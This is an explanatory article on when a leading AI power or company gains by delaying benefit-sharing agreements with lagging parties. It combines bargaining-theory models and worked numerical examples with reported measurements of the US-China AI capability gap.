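# Strategic delay in AI benefit-sharing negotiations while one side's lead grows

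## The parties, the shared gain and the fallback

Strategic delay in AI benefit-sharing negotiations means putting off a deal over the gains from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) in the hope of better terms later. In the simplest case, a leader in AI capability negotiates with a lagging party. Either can be a state, a coalition or a company. When the leader's position without a deal improves from year to year, it may gain more by stalling (putting off an agreement it could sign now) than by signing. Whether it does depends on a few quantities that can be defined exactly using bargaining theory, the branch of economics that studies how parties divide a joint gain.

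### What a leader can share

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), defines benefit sharing as efforts to support and speed up international access to AI's economic or wider social benefits. A leader can share the inputs to AI development (computing power, data, skilled people, training methods), access to finished systems, or money from profits and taxes. A summary of the same title by Clare, Manning and Dennis gives examples such as subsidised cloud computing for developers in poor countries, regional discounts, and a global fund that would hold shares in AI companies and pay dividends abroad.

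Benefits can also include a say in decisions. *Sharing the AI Windfall* (Justen, 2024) lists "seats at the table", which range from the right to add tests for new models to the right to decide whether to deploy them. Justen distinguishes benefit sharing, which leaves the balance of power between giver and receiver roughly unchanged, from power sharing, which changes it. Handing over model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or a veto over development counts as power sharing. Justen concedes that the line is blurry, since a large income that nobody can revoke is also a form of power. The distinction still matters for delay, because a benefit that changes the balance of power also changes the next negotiation. From here on, "benefit-sharing agreement" means any deal that gives parties income, access or influence from AI that another party developed, including deals Justen would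 class as power sharing.

Some definitions also put conditions on the receiver. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) combines redistribution and technology transfer with non-proliferation of dangerous capabilities, so the receiver must accept restraint in return for the benefits. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, suspect that the word "sharing" may hide dependency. This matters in bargaining because a country that has built its hospitals or banks around a foreign model is worse off if the supplier withdraws it than if it had never had the model.

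Access to some American AI models changed repeatedly in June 2026. According to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), the American developer Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, early that month after weeks of negotiation. On 12 June the US government barred non-US nationals from Mythos 5 and its sister model Fable 5. Bove (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the company suspended both models for everyone because the ban would have covered its own foreign staff. Days later, leaders of the G7 group of wealthy democracies discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to American models. These partners could be countries or companies, according to a diplomatic source cited in The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders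 discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*. The US government lifted the controls on 30 June.

### Who bargains

The United States and China are the obvious parties. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, cite figures from a United Nations scientific panel that put the American share of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers at about 75% and China's at about 15%. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) assumes that American models lead by around seven months, and adds that what each state wants from an agreement may be sensitive to the size of that gap. Almost every other country lags behind both and can bargain with either.

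Companies bargain too, sometimes alongside governments. Nine heads of state or government and nine companies, including OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic, signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026). The American and Chinese governments did not sign. The declaration covers safety rather than income, but it shows that companies can make commitments in their own name.

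Who counts as "the leader" is less clear when a company owns the model and a government controls its export. Justen notes that the gains may go mainly to the companies, which would leave Washington with higher tax revenue and little else to offer. In the Mythos case, the company made the offer and the government took it away. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) relays a report of a similar case in the autumn, when the Trump administration asked developers not to give Britain's AI Security Institute new models before release, and then dropped the request. Treating the leader as one party with one set of interests is therefore a simplification, which is reasonable where the government can block any deal it dislikes but poor where the company and the government want different things from the same talks.

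### Why a leader would share at all

Dennis and colleagues sort the motives into three groups. One is inclusive economic growth, meaning faster development in poorer countries and some protection for workers whose jobs AI takes over. Another is technological self-determination, a country's capacity to develop, adopt and regulate technology on its own terms. The remaining group is geopolitical, and here the leader wants something back. Dennis and colleagues describe four such aims:

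- getting other countries to adopt international safety standards, by making access conditional on them
- calming a race, by making it less costly to come second
- strengthening collective security, for instance by sharing AI that defends computer networks
- building partnerships that bring diplomatic support, markets or help against a rival

A serious moral argument supports growth and self-determination. In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, including people who contributed nothing directly to it. They treat the right to a say in governing the technology as a separate question. A leader persuaded by them would owe the lagging party a share, however weak that party was, and should not stall to get a larger share for itself.

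But a leader that gives out of duty is hardly bargaining, and Wiaterek and Snoeij judge that concern for global equity barely influences decisions. The conduct of the two largest powers fits that judgement, since both seem to want something in return for what they offer. Stan (2026) reported in *China pitches free AI for the developing world* that China was offering AI to developing countries while the G7 debated access to American models. Tanner and colleagues count 29 countries that signed the agreement to set up China's World AI Cooperation Organization, and 24 signatories to Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. The analysis of delay therefore starts from the geopolitical motive, under which a leader shares to get something in return and can consider whether it would get more by waiting a year.

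The leading side can gain concrete benefits from a deal. For example, the United States cannot enforce its chip export controls alone, because the supply chain runs through Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. A deal might also spare both sides duplicated development or a hurried race. Neither party can get these gains without the other's cooperation.

### Fallback, surplus and the equal-surplus rule

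A party's fallback, as used here, is what it gets each year without an agreement, excluding anything it might secure by force. Muthoo (2000), in *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory*, distinguishes two kinds of option using the example of a woman selling her house. The benefit of living in the house while she haggles with a buyer is her "inside option". A firm offer from another buyer is her "outside option", and accepting it ends the talks for good. The fallback is an inside option because a party receives it for as long as the parties disagree. For an AI leader, it consists of the revenue and security advantages of its own systems, less the cost of competing.

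The lagging party's fallback is usually better than nothing. A UN panel brief, summarised in Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026), describes three routes open to a country without a frontier developer: use existing systems, adapt openly available models, or build its own. Clare and colleagues point out that users in more than 150 countries have downloaded open models hundreds of millions of times. Anything the market would deliver anyway belongs in the fallback, so a leader adds nothing by offering it. A rival supplier can also improve the fallback, for example if a country in talks with Washington can get capable AI from China at no charge.

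The surplus is how much more an agreement yields than the two fallbacks combined. In Muthoo's example, the seller would accept £50,000 for the house and the buyer would pay up to £70,000, so they have a surplus of £20,000 to divide. If both are equally impatient, they will probably settle at £60,000. If the buyer is desperate and the seller is in no hurry, the price might be £69,000.

The standard measure of impatience is the discount factor, which is the value today of one unit received a year from now. With a discount factor of 0.9, a payment of 100 is worth 90 today if it is due in one year and 81 if it is due in two. A party with a low discount factor cares mostly about the present.

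The equal-surplus rule says that each side gets its fallback plus half the surplus. Write *T* for the yearly total under a deal, *a* for the leader's fallback and *b* for the lagging party's. Then

leader's share = *a* + (*T* − *a* − *b*)/2 = (*T* + *a* − *b*)/2

and the lagging party's share is (*T* + *b* − *a*)/2. The second form of the expression is the one to remember. With the total fixed, only the difference between the two fallbacks matters. A leader gains half a unit for every unit by which its own fallback rises, and also half a unit for every unit by which the other side's falls.

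Splitting the gains equally is different from splitting the total equally. In a textbook example from CORE Econ's *Sharing the economic benefits*, a worker with a fallback of 50 and a firm with a fallback of 60 divide 220 between them. If each gets 110, the worker is 60 better off than without a deal and the firm only 50. For each to gain 55, the worker must get 105 and the firm 115.

Rasmusen (2020), in *Back to Bargaining Basics*, notes that the economics literature has two separate justifications for splitting the shared gain equally. In 1950, John Nash wrote down conditions that a reasonable settlement should meet, among them that it wastes nothing and treats identical parties alike. He proved that the only settlement that meets them all is the one that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over their fallbacks. If the parties are dividing something like money and neither minds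 risk, that product is largest when their gains are equal.

In 1982, Ariel Rubinstein modelled the bargaining process itself. Two parties take turns making offers, and each refusal delays agreement by one round. The proposer therefore offers just enough that the other party gains nothing by waiting. If both parties have the same discount factor *d* per round, the first proposer keeps 1/(1 + *d*) of the surplus. That share is about 53% when *d* is 0.9, and it approaches one half as the rounds get shorter.

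An equal split of the surplus is a convenient starting point, but real talks may well depart from it. Muthoo argues that poor countries are typically more impatient than rich ones and so get worse trade deals, and in Rasmusen's model the more risk-averse party gets a smaller share. Both effects would probably favour an AI leader, so assuming an equal split, if anything, overstates the lagging party's share.

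### A running example

Suppose an agreement between a leader and a lagging party yields 100 a year. Without an agreement, the leader gets 40 this year and the lagging party gets 20. The leader's lead then grows, and from next year on these fallbacks are 60 and 10. Both sides have a discount factor of 0.9. They apply the equal-surplus rule to the fallbacks of the year in which they sign, and the resulting shares are permanent.

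| | Signed this year | Signed next year |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's fallback | 40 | 60 |
| Lagging party's fallback | 20 | 10 |
| Surplus | 40 | 30 |
| Leader's yearly share | 60 | 75 |
| Lagging party's yearly share | 40 | 25 |

This year the fallbacks add up to 60, leaving a surplus of 40. Each side takes 20 of it, which makes the split 60/40. Next year the fallbacks add up to 70 and the surplus shrinks to 30, so each side takes 15 and the split becomes 75/25. The leader's share rises even though the deal is worth less relative to having no deal. Of the leader's extra 15 a year, 10 comes from the rise in its own fallback and 5 from the fall in the lagging party's.

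The figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured such quantities for a real negotiation. The example assumes that the parties can value income, access and influence on one scale and divide them in any proportion, which is easy for money but hard for a veto. It also assumes that the parties' fallbacks in the year of signing determine their shares, although negotiators who look ahead could account for next year's expected strength in this year's terms.

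In Muthoo's basic account, two parties who both value time have every reason to settle at once, and delay comes mainly from commitment tactics or from facts that only one side knows. That account assumes fixed fallbacks. If the fallbacks change over time, the leader can have a reason to wait even when both sides know everything and neither is bluffing. Under the assumptions above, a leader that waits would give up 20 this year (a share of 60 minus a fallback of 40) in return for 15 more in each later year. Whether waiting is worthwhile depends on the discount factor.

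The rule also applies to a lagging party, which has a reason to stall if it expects its own fallback to rise because of a strong new open model, a domestic chip plant or a better offer from a rival supplier. Justen sees a more active version of the same problem. If states believe that the United States will pay them to slow their AI programmes, they may speed those programmes up first so that they have more to sell.

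## Establishing whether the leader's fallback is improving

The running example assumes that within a year the leader's fallback rises from 40 to 60 and the lagging party's falls from 20 to 10. Before it stalls, a real leader should check that a similar shift is likely. That depends on whether its capability lead is growing, whether the lead will last until it signs, and whether greater capability brings it more income or security without a deal. If any of these conditions fails, waiting probably gains it little.

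### Measurements of the lead

Epoch AI, a research group, combines the results of many tests into the Epoch Capabilities Index. By this measure, American developers have built every frontier model since 2023. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months, in data through December 2025.

More recent figures mostly compare closed models, which developers offer only through their own services, with open-weight models, which anyone can download. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) puts the average gap since January at four months and 8 index points. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated the gap at three months, or about 7 points. This comparison is also a rough guide to the US-China gap, because the strongest open-weight models are Chinese and the strongest closed models are American.

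Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured each open-weight model's lag from the first day a public closed model had matched its score. On 3 December the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese developer Moonshot, scored 337 against 368 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, and was 93 days behind. It had been 64 days behind when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, because a lag measured to the current date grows by a day every day until the next release. The lag at release is a fairer comparison, and it was 130 days for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. By that measure Chinese developers have been catching up, although three releases are weak evidence of a trend.

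A different index from the same testing firm, Artificial Analysis, suggests the opposite. In October, as Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Kimi scored 55 on the firm's Intelligence Index, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. By 8 December, American companies held all top ten places. According to Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), the best Chinese model was then 18 points behind the leader, up from 4 in January. Part of this increase comes from a new version of the index, which gives 60% of the weight to unpublished questions and 55% to complex, multi-step tasks. The rest seems real, because in little more than a month the best American score rose by 7 points and the best Chinese score by 1, which widened the gap from 12 to 18.

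Percentage estimates of the American lead over China vary just as much. Business Today (2026) reported that Stanford University's AI Index called the gap "effectively closed", with an American lead of 2.7% in March. According to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), Bloomberg Intelligence found a gap of 6% in June, down from an average of 10–15% over the previous year. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave a figure of about 3%. These figures come from different tests, so they cannot be read as a trend.

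The choice of test probably explains much of the disagreement. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found open models four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can prepare for a public test, deliberately or not, and lagging developers may have more reason to. A leader measuring its real lead should therefore give more weight to private tests, and should compare its lead on two dates only if the same tests were used on both. By that standard, the lead in late 2026 is between two and ten months. There is decent evidence that it widened in November, but much weaker evidence of any longer trend.

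### A steady lag can hide a widening gap

The lag is the time the trailing party needs to reach the leader's present level, and the gap is the difference in what the two sides can do today. The lag and the gap can change differently, so a leader that watches only the lag may miss a change in its position.

The evaluation organisation METR measures capability by task length, meaning the time a skilled person needs for a task that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that this length now doubles about every 3.6 months. Suppose the lagging party stays exactly 7.2 months behind. That is two doublings, so the leader's models always handle tasks four times as long. In general, a lag of *L* months and a doubling time of *D* months give a ratio of 2^(*L*/*D*). The ratio stays constant, but the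 difference in hours does not:

| Months from now | Lagging party's task length | Leader's task length | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 4 hours | 4 | 3 hours |
| 7.2 | 4 hours | 16 hours | 4 | 12 hours |
| 14.4 | 16 hours | 64 hours | 4 | 48 hours |

On Epoch's index, the same steady lag means a constant gap in points only while the pace of progress is constant. The frontier has risen in a straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year, so a lag of seven months equals about 8 points. If progress doubled to 28 points a year, the same lag would equal about 16 points. In Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), three of four capability measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Converting a lag into points is also unreliable over short periods. At 14 points a year, four months should equal less than 5 points, but Edwards and Emberson found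 8, perhaps because scores jump when new models arrive.

The right scale for a bargaining problem depends on what the leader gains from being ahead. In software security, for example, the lag determines how long the leader can find flaws that its rival cannot, and the gap determines how many it finds in that time. If the value of AI grows with the length of task it can do, a steady lag is enough to raise the leader's fallback relative to the lagging party's, but if it grows in line with index points, a steady lag leaves the difference between the fallbacks roughly unchanged. Nobody has shown which assumption is closer to the truth, and neither scale measures value in money.

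### Whether the lead will last

In the running example, the shares become permanent on signing, so the leader only has to stay ahead until then, at least if the lagging party accepts terms based on the fallbacks each side has that year. A lagging party that expected to catch up soon afterwards would hold out for more.

The main reason to expect a lasting lead is that AI now speeds up AI research. METR studied this at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the result: capability there advanced about twice as fast from October 2025 to October 2026 as in the twelve months before, and AI is probably the main reason the faster pace has continued. Cotra then works out how much faster the researchers themselves must be:

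1. Capability depends on computing power as well as on better methods. If better methods alone doubled overall progress, they must have improved more than twice as fast, perhaps 2.5 to 3 times. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.
2. Finding better methods takes experiments as well as labour. In a simple model where the two matter equally, the speed-up in labour is the square of the speed-up in methods, or about 4 to 9 times.
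3. The easiest ideas go first, so holding the faster pace takes more labour over time. That raises the estimate for today to about 10 times.

Anthropic's staff informally estimate about 12 times. One reason for caution is that, on this argument, help from AI must keep growing just to hold the new pace if computing power does not grow faster too. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottleneck so far, and it gives the uncertainty around the doubling as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, partly to avoid helping other developers.

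Even a solid finding about one company would not show what happens to the lead, which depends on the difference in speed between the two sides. If the leader doubled its pace and the lagging party did not, the leader would pull ahead by an extra year's worth of progress at the old rate every twelve months. If the lagging party got the same boost seven months later, when its own models reached the necessary level, it would stay seven months behind, but the gap in capability would widen. The lagging party could also buy access to the leader's models and speed up almost at once. This is less likely for China because experiments need chips as well as ideas, and China has less computing power. Huxiu relays an estimate that a leading American lab has more than 36 times the computing power of the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

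Several forces work against a lasting lead, and the leader can control some of them. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (2026), tilmanr and Schaeffer divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part and a part derived from the United States. The derived part includes gains from smuggled chips, espionage and distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). They single out distillation because its effect is plausibly large and American companies may be able to reduce it. In the headline of *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) puts the possible lag at up to nine months and names export controls and a crackdown on distillation among the causes.

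A leader that stalls earns its fallback partly by selling access to its models, and every sale gives rivals some chance to learn from those models through distillation. Restricting access protects the lead but reduces revenue. The lagging party can use distillation to stay close but not to get ahead, because the method needs a stronger model to copy from.

Open weights and falling costs are harder to control. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and by December the open-weight DeepSeek V3 had almost matched it, with 94.1 points against 95.5 on SemiAnalysis's composite score. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it cannot recall them. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a capability that costs $100 to use today would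 cost less than $8 next year, so the leader cannot rely for long on what it has already built.

The lagging party's models are not always cheaper, however. In Huxiu's figures, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 at an average cost of $1.01 per task, while the Chinese model GLM-5.4 scored 42 at $5.08. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* suggests that closed developers may also learn from their users in ways that open ones cannot, by training directly on feedback. The United States seems likely to still be ahead of China in a year, but it is much less clear that its lead will be larger.

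### Whether capability becomes bargaining strength

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses separate variables for the capability gap and for what winning is worth. The second runs from 0, where the winner gains no advantage over the loser, to 1, where the winner takes everything. This second variable is often left out of discussions about who is ahead in AI, but if it is close to 0, a leader gets little from even a huge gap.

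The extreme case is a decisive strategic advantage, the ability to impose one's preferred outcomes on all rivals and keep that ability. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) attribute the claim that advanced AI could provide this advantage to Aschenbrenner and to Hendrycks and colleagues. In one scenario, a small lead compounds into a large one, and the leader uses its AI to design new weapons or cripple a rival's networks, to the point where nuclear deterrence no longer protects the rival.

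The doubts concern that last step. Patell and Guest cite Coates, as well as Winter-Levy and Lalwani, for the view that the leader would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation below a disastrous level, which requires meeting many demanding technical conditions at once. Coates concludes that a leader with sole possession of powerful AI would be unlikely to meet them. This side of the argument looks stronger, because a rival could retaliate with even a small surviving part of its nuclear force, so the leader would have to succeed against nearly all of it. But the capabilities in question do not exist yet, so neither side's view has been tested.

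The dispute matters less for calculating the leader's fallback than for understanding what the lagging party fears. A decisive advantage would work mainly through coercion, which the fallback excludes, so the leader should not count it as a rise from 40 to 60 in what it earns peacefully. But the lagging party may act against a threat that is only possible.

A leader's peaceful fallback depends on how much its companies, hospitals and armed forces use AI. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan accept that capabilities will keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. If they are right, a leader that waits a year may have a far better model but only a slightly higher income, because its customers have barely adapted to the previous one.

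Some evidence from inside the AI industry suggests that benchmarks overstate how well AI performs in practical work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared task lengths extrapolated from benchmarks with those that OpenAI and Google see in their own work. At a success rate of 80%, the extrapolations were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. METR also asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Progress is fastest on tasks where a computer can check the answer, which is not possible for a lot of valuable work.

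Slow adoption limits security gains less than economic gains. A small team can use a model to find software flaws without reorganising a whole economy, so the security part of the leader's fallback may closely follow model capability. It can also weaken quickly. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test in which GLM 5.3, a Chinese model, turned Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users into working attacks on six releases.

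If a leader stays ahead only by spending ever more on chips and research, its lead can grow while its fallback stays flat.

### When the lagging party gains and still loses ground

Diffusion, the spread of AI from the leader to everyone else, can make the lagging party better off without a deal and still weaken its bargaining position. In a variant of the running example, open models and falling prices raise the lagging party's fallback from 20 to 25 next year, instead of letting it fall to 10. The leader's fallback still rises from 40 to 60.

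The two fallbacks then add up to 85, leaving a surplus of 15. Each side takes 7.5 of it, which gives the leader 67.5 and the lagging party 32.5. The lagging party's fallback has improved by 5, but its share under a deal is 7.5 lower than the 40 it would have had this year, because the difference between the fallbacks has grown from 20 to 35. To keep its share at 40, it would need a fallback of 40. The fallbacks would then add up to 100, leaving no surplus to negotiate over.

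So when poorer countries get better AI every year, this weakens a leader's reason to stall but does not necessarily remove it. In this variant, the leader still gains 7.5 a year by waiting, instead of 15. The calculation also assumes that the yearly total stays at 100. If AI made the agreement more valuable, both sides could get more than these figures suggest, even as the leader's share grew.

### Observations that would settle it

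Benchmarks are only indirect evidence of how good a leader's fallback is. What the leader earns and can do without an agreement is more direct evidence, and some of it is public.

| What to observe | Fallback rising | Fallback flat | Fallback falling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of the leader's best models | Customers pay a growing premium over the cheapest model that does the job | The premium holds | The leader cuts prices to keep its customers |
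| Income after the cost of competing | Income grows faster than spending on chips and research | Both grow by the same amount | Spending grows faster |
| Countries outside the talks | They offer more in return for access | They accept last year's terms | They switch to a rival supplier or to open models |
| Software security | The leader finds and fixes more flaws before rivals can exploit them | Its head start is worth the same each year | Rivals find the same flaws almost as soon |

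The same questions apply to the lagging party, along with the question of how much of its progress was homegrown. The next few models it releases after the leader restricts chips or blocks distillation will show this. If they arrive on time and score well on unpublished tests, the lagging party's fallback is stronger than the leader may have assumed. If they are delayed by several months, the leader has found a way to weaken it.

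## Calculating whether the leader gains by waiting

A leader whose fallback is likely to rise can expect better terms next year, but waiting means going a year without an agreement. Whether waiting is worthwhile depends on the leader's fallback this year, the shares it would get by signing this year and by signing next year, and its discount factor.

### The waiting test

The leader's fallback this year is *a*, and its discount factor is *d*. Its yearly share is *s* if it signs now and *s′* if it signs next year. As before, the shares become permanent on signing. An income of 1 a year that starts now and never ends is worth 1 + *d* + *d*² + ... = 1/(1 − *d*), which is 10 when *d* is 0.9.

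A leader that signs now gets *s* every year, which is worth *s*/(1 − *d*) today. A leader that waits gets *a* this year and *s′* in every later year, which is worth *a* + *ds′*/(1 − *d*). Waiting is better if this sum is larger than *s*/(1 − *d*). Multiplying both sides by 1 − *d* and rearranging gives the test:

*d*(*s′* − *s*) > (1 − *d*)(*s* − *a*)

The left side is the rise in the leader's share, discounted because it starts a year late. The right side is based on the leader's present gain over its fallback, which it gives up by waiting. The factor 1 − *d* appears because the leader loses that gain for only one year, while the higher share is permanent.

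In the running example, the share rises by 15, from 60 to 75, and the present gain is 20. The left side is 0.9 × 15 = 13.5 and the right side is 0.1 × 20 = 2, so the leader should wait.

| Value today | Sign now | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|
| Leader | 600 | 40 + 675 = 715 |
| Lagging party | 400 | 20 + 225 = 245 |
| Both together | 1,000 | 960 |

The leader gains 115 by waiting and the lagging party loses 155. The difference of 40 is this year's surplus, which nobody receives.

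Waiting is like an investment of 20 that returns 15 a year, or 75%. This is far above the break-even return of about 11%, which is the interest rate that corresponds to a discount factor of 0.9.

Under the equal-surplus rule, the test can do without the shares. With the yearly total fixed, the leader's share rises by half of any increase in the difference between the fallbacks, and its present gain is half the surplus. The halves cancel, so waiting pays if

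*d* × (increase in the difference between the fallbacks) > (1 − *d*) × (this year's surplus)

The difference grows from 20 to 50 in the example, so the left side is 0.9 × 30 = 27 and the right side is 0.1 × 40 = 4. This form makes it easier to see why the leader is less likely to gain by delaying a valuable agreement. If a deal adds little to what the parties already have, the leader loses little by putting it off, and even a slowly growing lead is enough to make waiting worthwhile.

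### Where stalling stops paying

The rows of the next table differ in how the fallbacks change. In every row, signing now is worth 600 to the leader, and the value of waiting is calculated with a discount factor of 0.9.

| Fallbacks next year (leader, lagging party) | Leader's share if it signs next year | Value of waiting to the leader | Waiting pays if the discount factor is above |
|---|---|---|---|
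| 60, 10 (running example) | 75 | 715 | 0.57 |
| 60, 25 (open models help the lagging party) | 67.5 | 647.5 | 0.73 |
| 50, 20 | 65 | 625 | 0.80 |
| 45, 20 | 62.5 | 602.5 | 0.89 |
| 42, 20 | 61 | 589 | 0.95 |

If the lagging party's fallback stays at 20, the leader breaks even by waiting a year when its own fallback rises from 40 to about 44.4. A leader this patient therefore gains by stalling if its fallback grows by more than about 11% in that year.

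In the running example, an impatient leader would sign now only if it valued 100 due next year at less than 57 today. Few governments or companies are that impatient about money. But a politician who expects to lose the next election might be, and so might a company running out of cash.

The leader can gain by waiting even if its fallback takes years to rise. Suppose the fallbacks stay at 40 and 20 for several years, then move to 60 and 10. Signing now is worth 600 to the leader. Waiting would be worth 607 if the move came after five years and 586 if it came after six, so the leader would prefer to wait only in the five-year case.

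The leader also benefits less from waiting if the agreement's gains end on a known date, because it has less time to enjoy better terms. If the gains last two years, counting this one, signing now is worth 114 and waiting is worth 107.5. If they last three years, signing now is worth about 163 and waiting about 168, so the leader stalls.

Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, reaches the same conclusion with a different model. He shows that caring about the future can make it harder for states to reach an agreement. The longer a deal will last and the more the parties value later years, the more each gains by holding out for better terms. Scholars of international relations had argued that caring about the future makes cooperation easier, and Fearon accepts this for keeping an agreement, because each state has more to lose if it cheats and the agreement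 collapses.

A leader also has to allow for being wrong about its prospects. Suppose the fallbacks either move to 60 and 10 or stay where they are. By waiting, the leader loses 20 if they stay and gains 115 if they move. A risk-neutral leader should wait if it thinks the chance of the move is above about 15%.

That threshold is low only because the worst case is mild. Suppose instead that the lagging party could overtake the leader, which would change the fallbacks to 30 for the leader and 40 for the lagging party. In that case, the leader's share next year would be 45, and waiting would be worth 445, or 155 less than signing now. To justify waiting, the leader would need about a 57% chance that its lead will grow. Since the evidence for a widening AI lead is weak beyond a few months, a leader in practice should probably focus more on how much it could lose than on estimating its gain exactly.

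The talks might also collapse during the year of waiting. In the running example this would hardly hurt the leader, because its fallback next year is 60, the same as its share under a deal signed now. The leader would end up with 580, only 20 less than if it had signed. The lagging party would end up with 110 instead of 400.

These figures leave out the lagging party's response. If that party races or tries to stop the leader, waiting is worth less than the test indicates.

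### Why a rising fallback is not enough

A serious objection is that the test compares waiting only with a permanent 60/40 split, but the parties could sign other deals today that both would prefer to waiting.

Waiting gives the leader 715 and the lagging party 245. Signing now saves the 40 that waiting would waste. If the parties split that 40 equally, through a permanent split of 73.5/26.5, the leader gets 735 and the lagging party 265. Any permanent share for the leader between 71.5 and 75.5 makes both better off than waiting. The relevant comparison for the lagging party is the 245 it would get if the leader stalled, not the 40 a year it would like.

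So two parties who can foresee how next year's negotiation would go should account for it in this year's terms. The 73.5/26.5 deal may not be available, for instance if the leader could reopen the deal after growing stronger. The parties could instead agree one year at a time, splitting the benefits 60/40 this year and 75/25 in each later year. The leader then gets 60 + 675 = 735 and the lagging party gets 40 + 225 = 265.

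The totals match because both arrangements give each party the value of its fallbacks plus half of every year's surplus. Yearly deals need no promise about the future, since each one reflects the balance of strength at signing. A leader that turned down this year's deal would lose 20 and gain nothing, because next year's terms would be 75/25 either way. A rising fallback therefore explains why a leader gets more over time, but not why it would delay.

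The best-known formal argument against delay is the alternating-offers model in Rubinstein's *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (1982), which also covers parties who differ in patience. Suppose the leader proposes first. Let *d*₁ be the leader's discount factor per round and *d*₂ the lagging party's. Let *x* be the fraction of the surplus that the leader keeps when it proposes, and *y* the fraction that the lagging party keeps when it proposes.

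1. If the lagging party refuses, it can propose in the next round and get *y*, which is worth *d*₂*y* now. The leader therefore offers exactly *d*₂*y* and keeps *x* = 1 − *d*₂*y*.
2. By the same reasoning, the lagging party would keep *y* = 1 − *d*₁*x* when its turn came.
3. Substituting for *y* gives *x* = (1 − *d*₂)/(1 − *d*₁*d*₂).

If the leader's discount factor is 0.95 and the lagging party's is 0.85, the leader keeps about 78% of the surplus. Patience greatly increases a party's share in this model, but the patient party does not have to wait to benefit. The other side can work out what waiting would lead to and concedes that much in the opening round. Rubinstein also considers parties who lose a fixed amount per round instead of discounting. If the first proposer loses less per round than the other party, it gets the whole surplus, again without delay.

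In Rubinstein's model, neither side becomes stronger or weaker over time. *Legislative Bargaining with Changing Political Power* (Ortner, 2013) models two political parties that negotiate over a policy while their support among voters rises and falls at random. The party with more support makes the offers. The weaker party accepts any offer at least as good as what it expects from waiting, including the chance that it will soon be the stronger one. The stronger party offers exactly that much, and they agree at once.

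Ortner's result matters for AI talks because it covers the case where everyone expects the balance of strength to change. But it concerns who gets to make offers, while the AI example concerns what each side receives without a deal. *The Inefficient Use of Power* (Powell 2004) is more general. It shows that two parties always reach an efficient outcome if they can pay each other freely and can commit to a division of all future gains, even when the amount they divide changes at random. So if an AI leader stalls and wastes 40, at least one of those conditions must fail.

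### When delay is efficient

Delay wastes nothing if, for example, the parties are dividing a one-off prize that grows faster than they discount it. If they can divide 100 today or 120 next year, and their discount factor is 0.9, next year's prize is worth 108 today and they should both want to wait. Most benefit-sharing agreements probably don't fit this case, because they yield something every year. An agreement signed now also covers the later years in which AI is worth more, so growth in the total is not by itself a reason to delay signing.

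McClellan's *Outside Options and Optimal Bargaining Dynamics* (2021) gives a subtler reason to wait. One party has an outside option (an alternative that ends the talks) whose value changes at random, and both sides can see its current value. For example, a worker might negotiate with one firm while other firms may make offers. McClellan assumes that the option's value is not expected to grow faster than the discount rate, so the worker would have no reason to wait if there were no prospect of a deal.

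Waiting can still help, as in the following example. A deal between the worker and the firm is worth 100 in total, and the firm gets nothing if the worker leaves. The worker's outside option is worth 90 today. Next year it will be worth either 140 or 40, with equal probability, so its expected value stays at 90.

- If they settle today, they share 100. The worker insists on at least 90, which leaves the firm at most 10.
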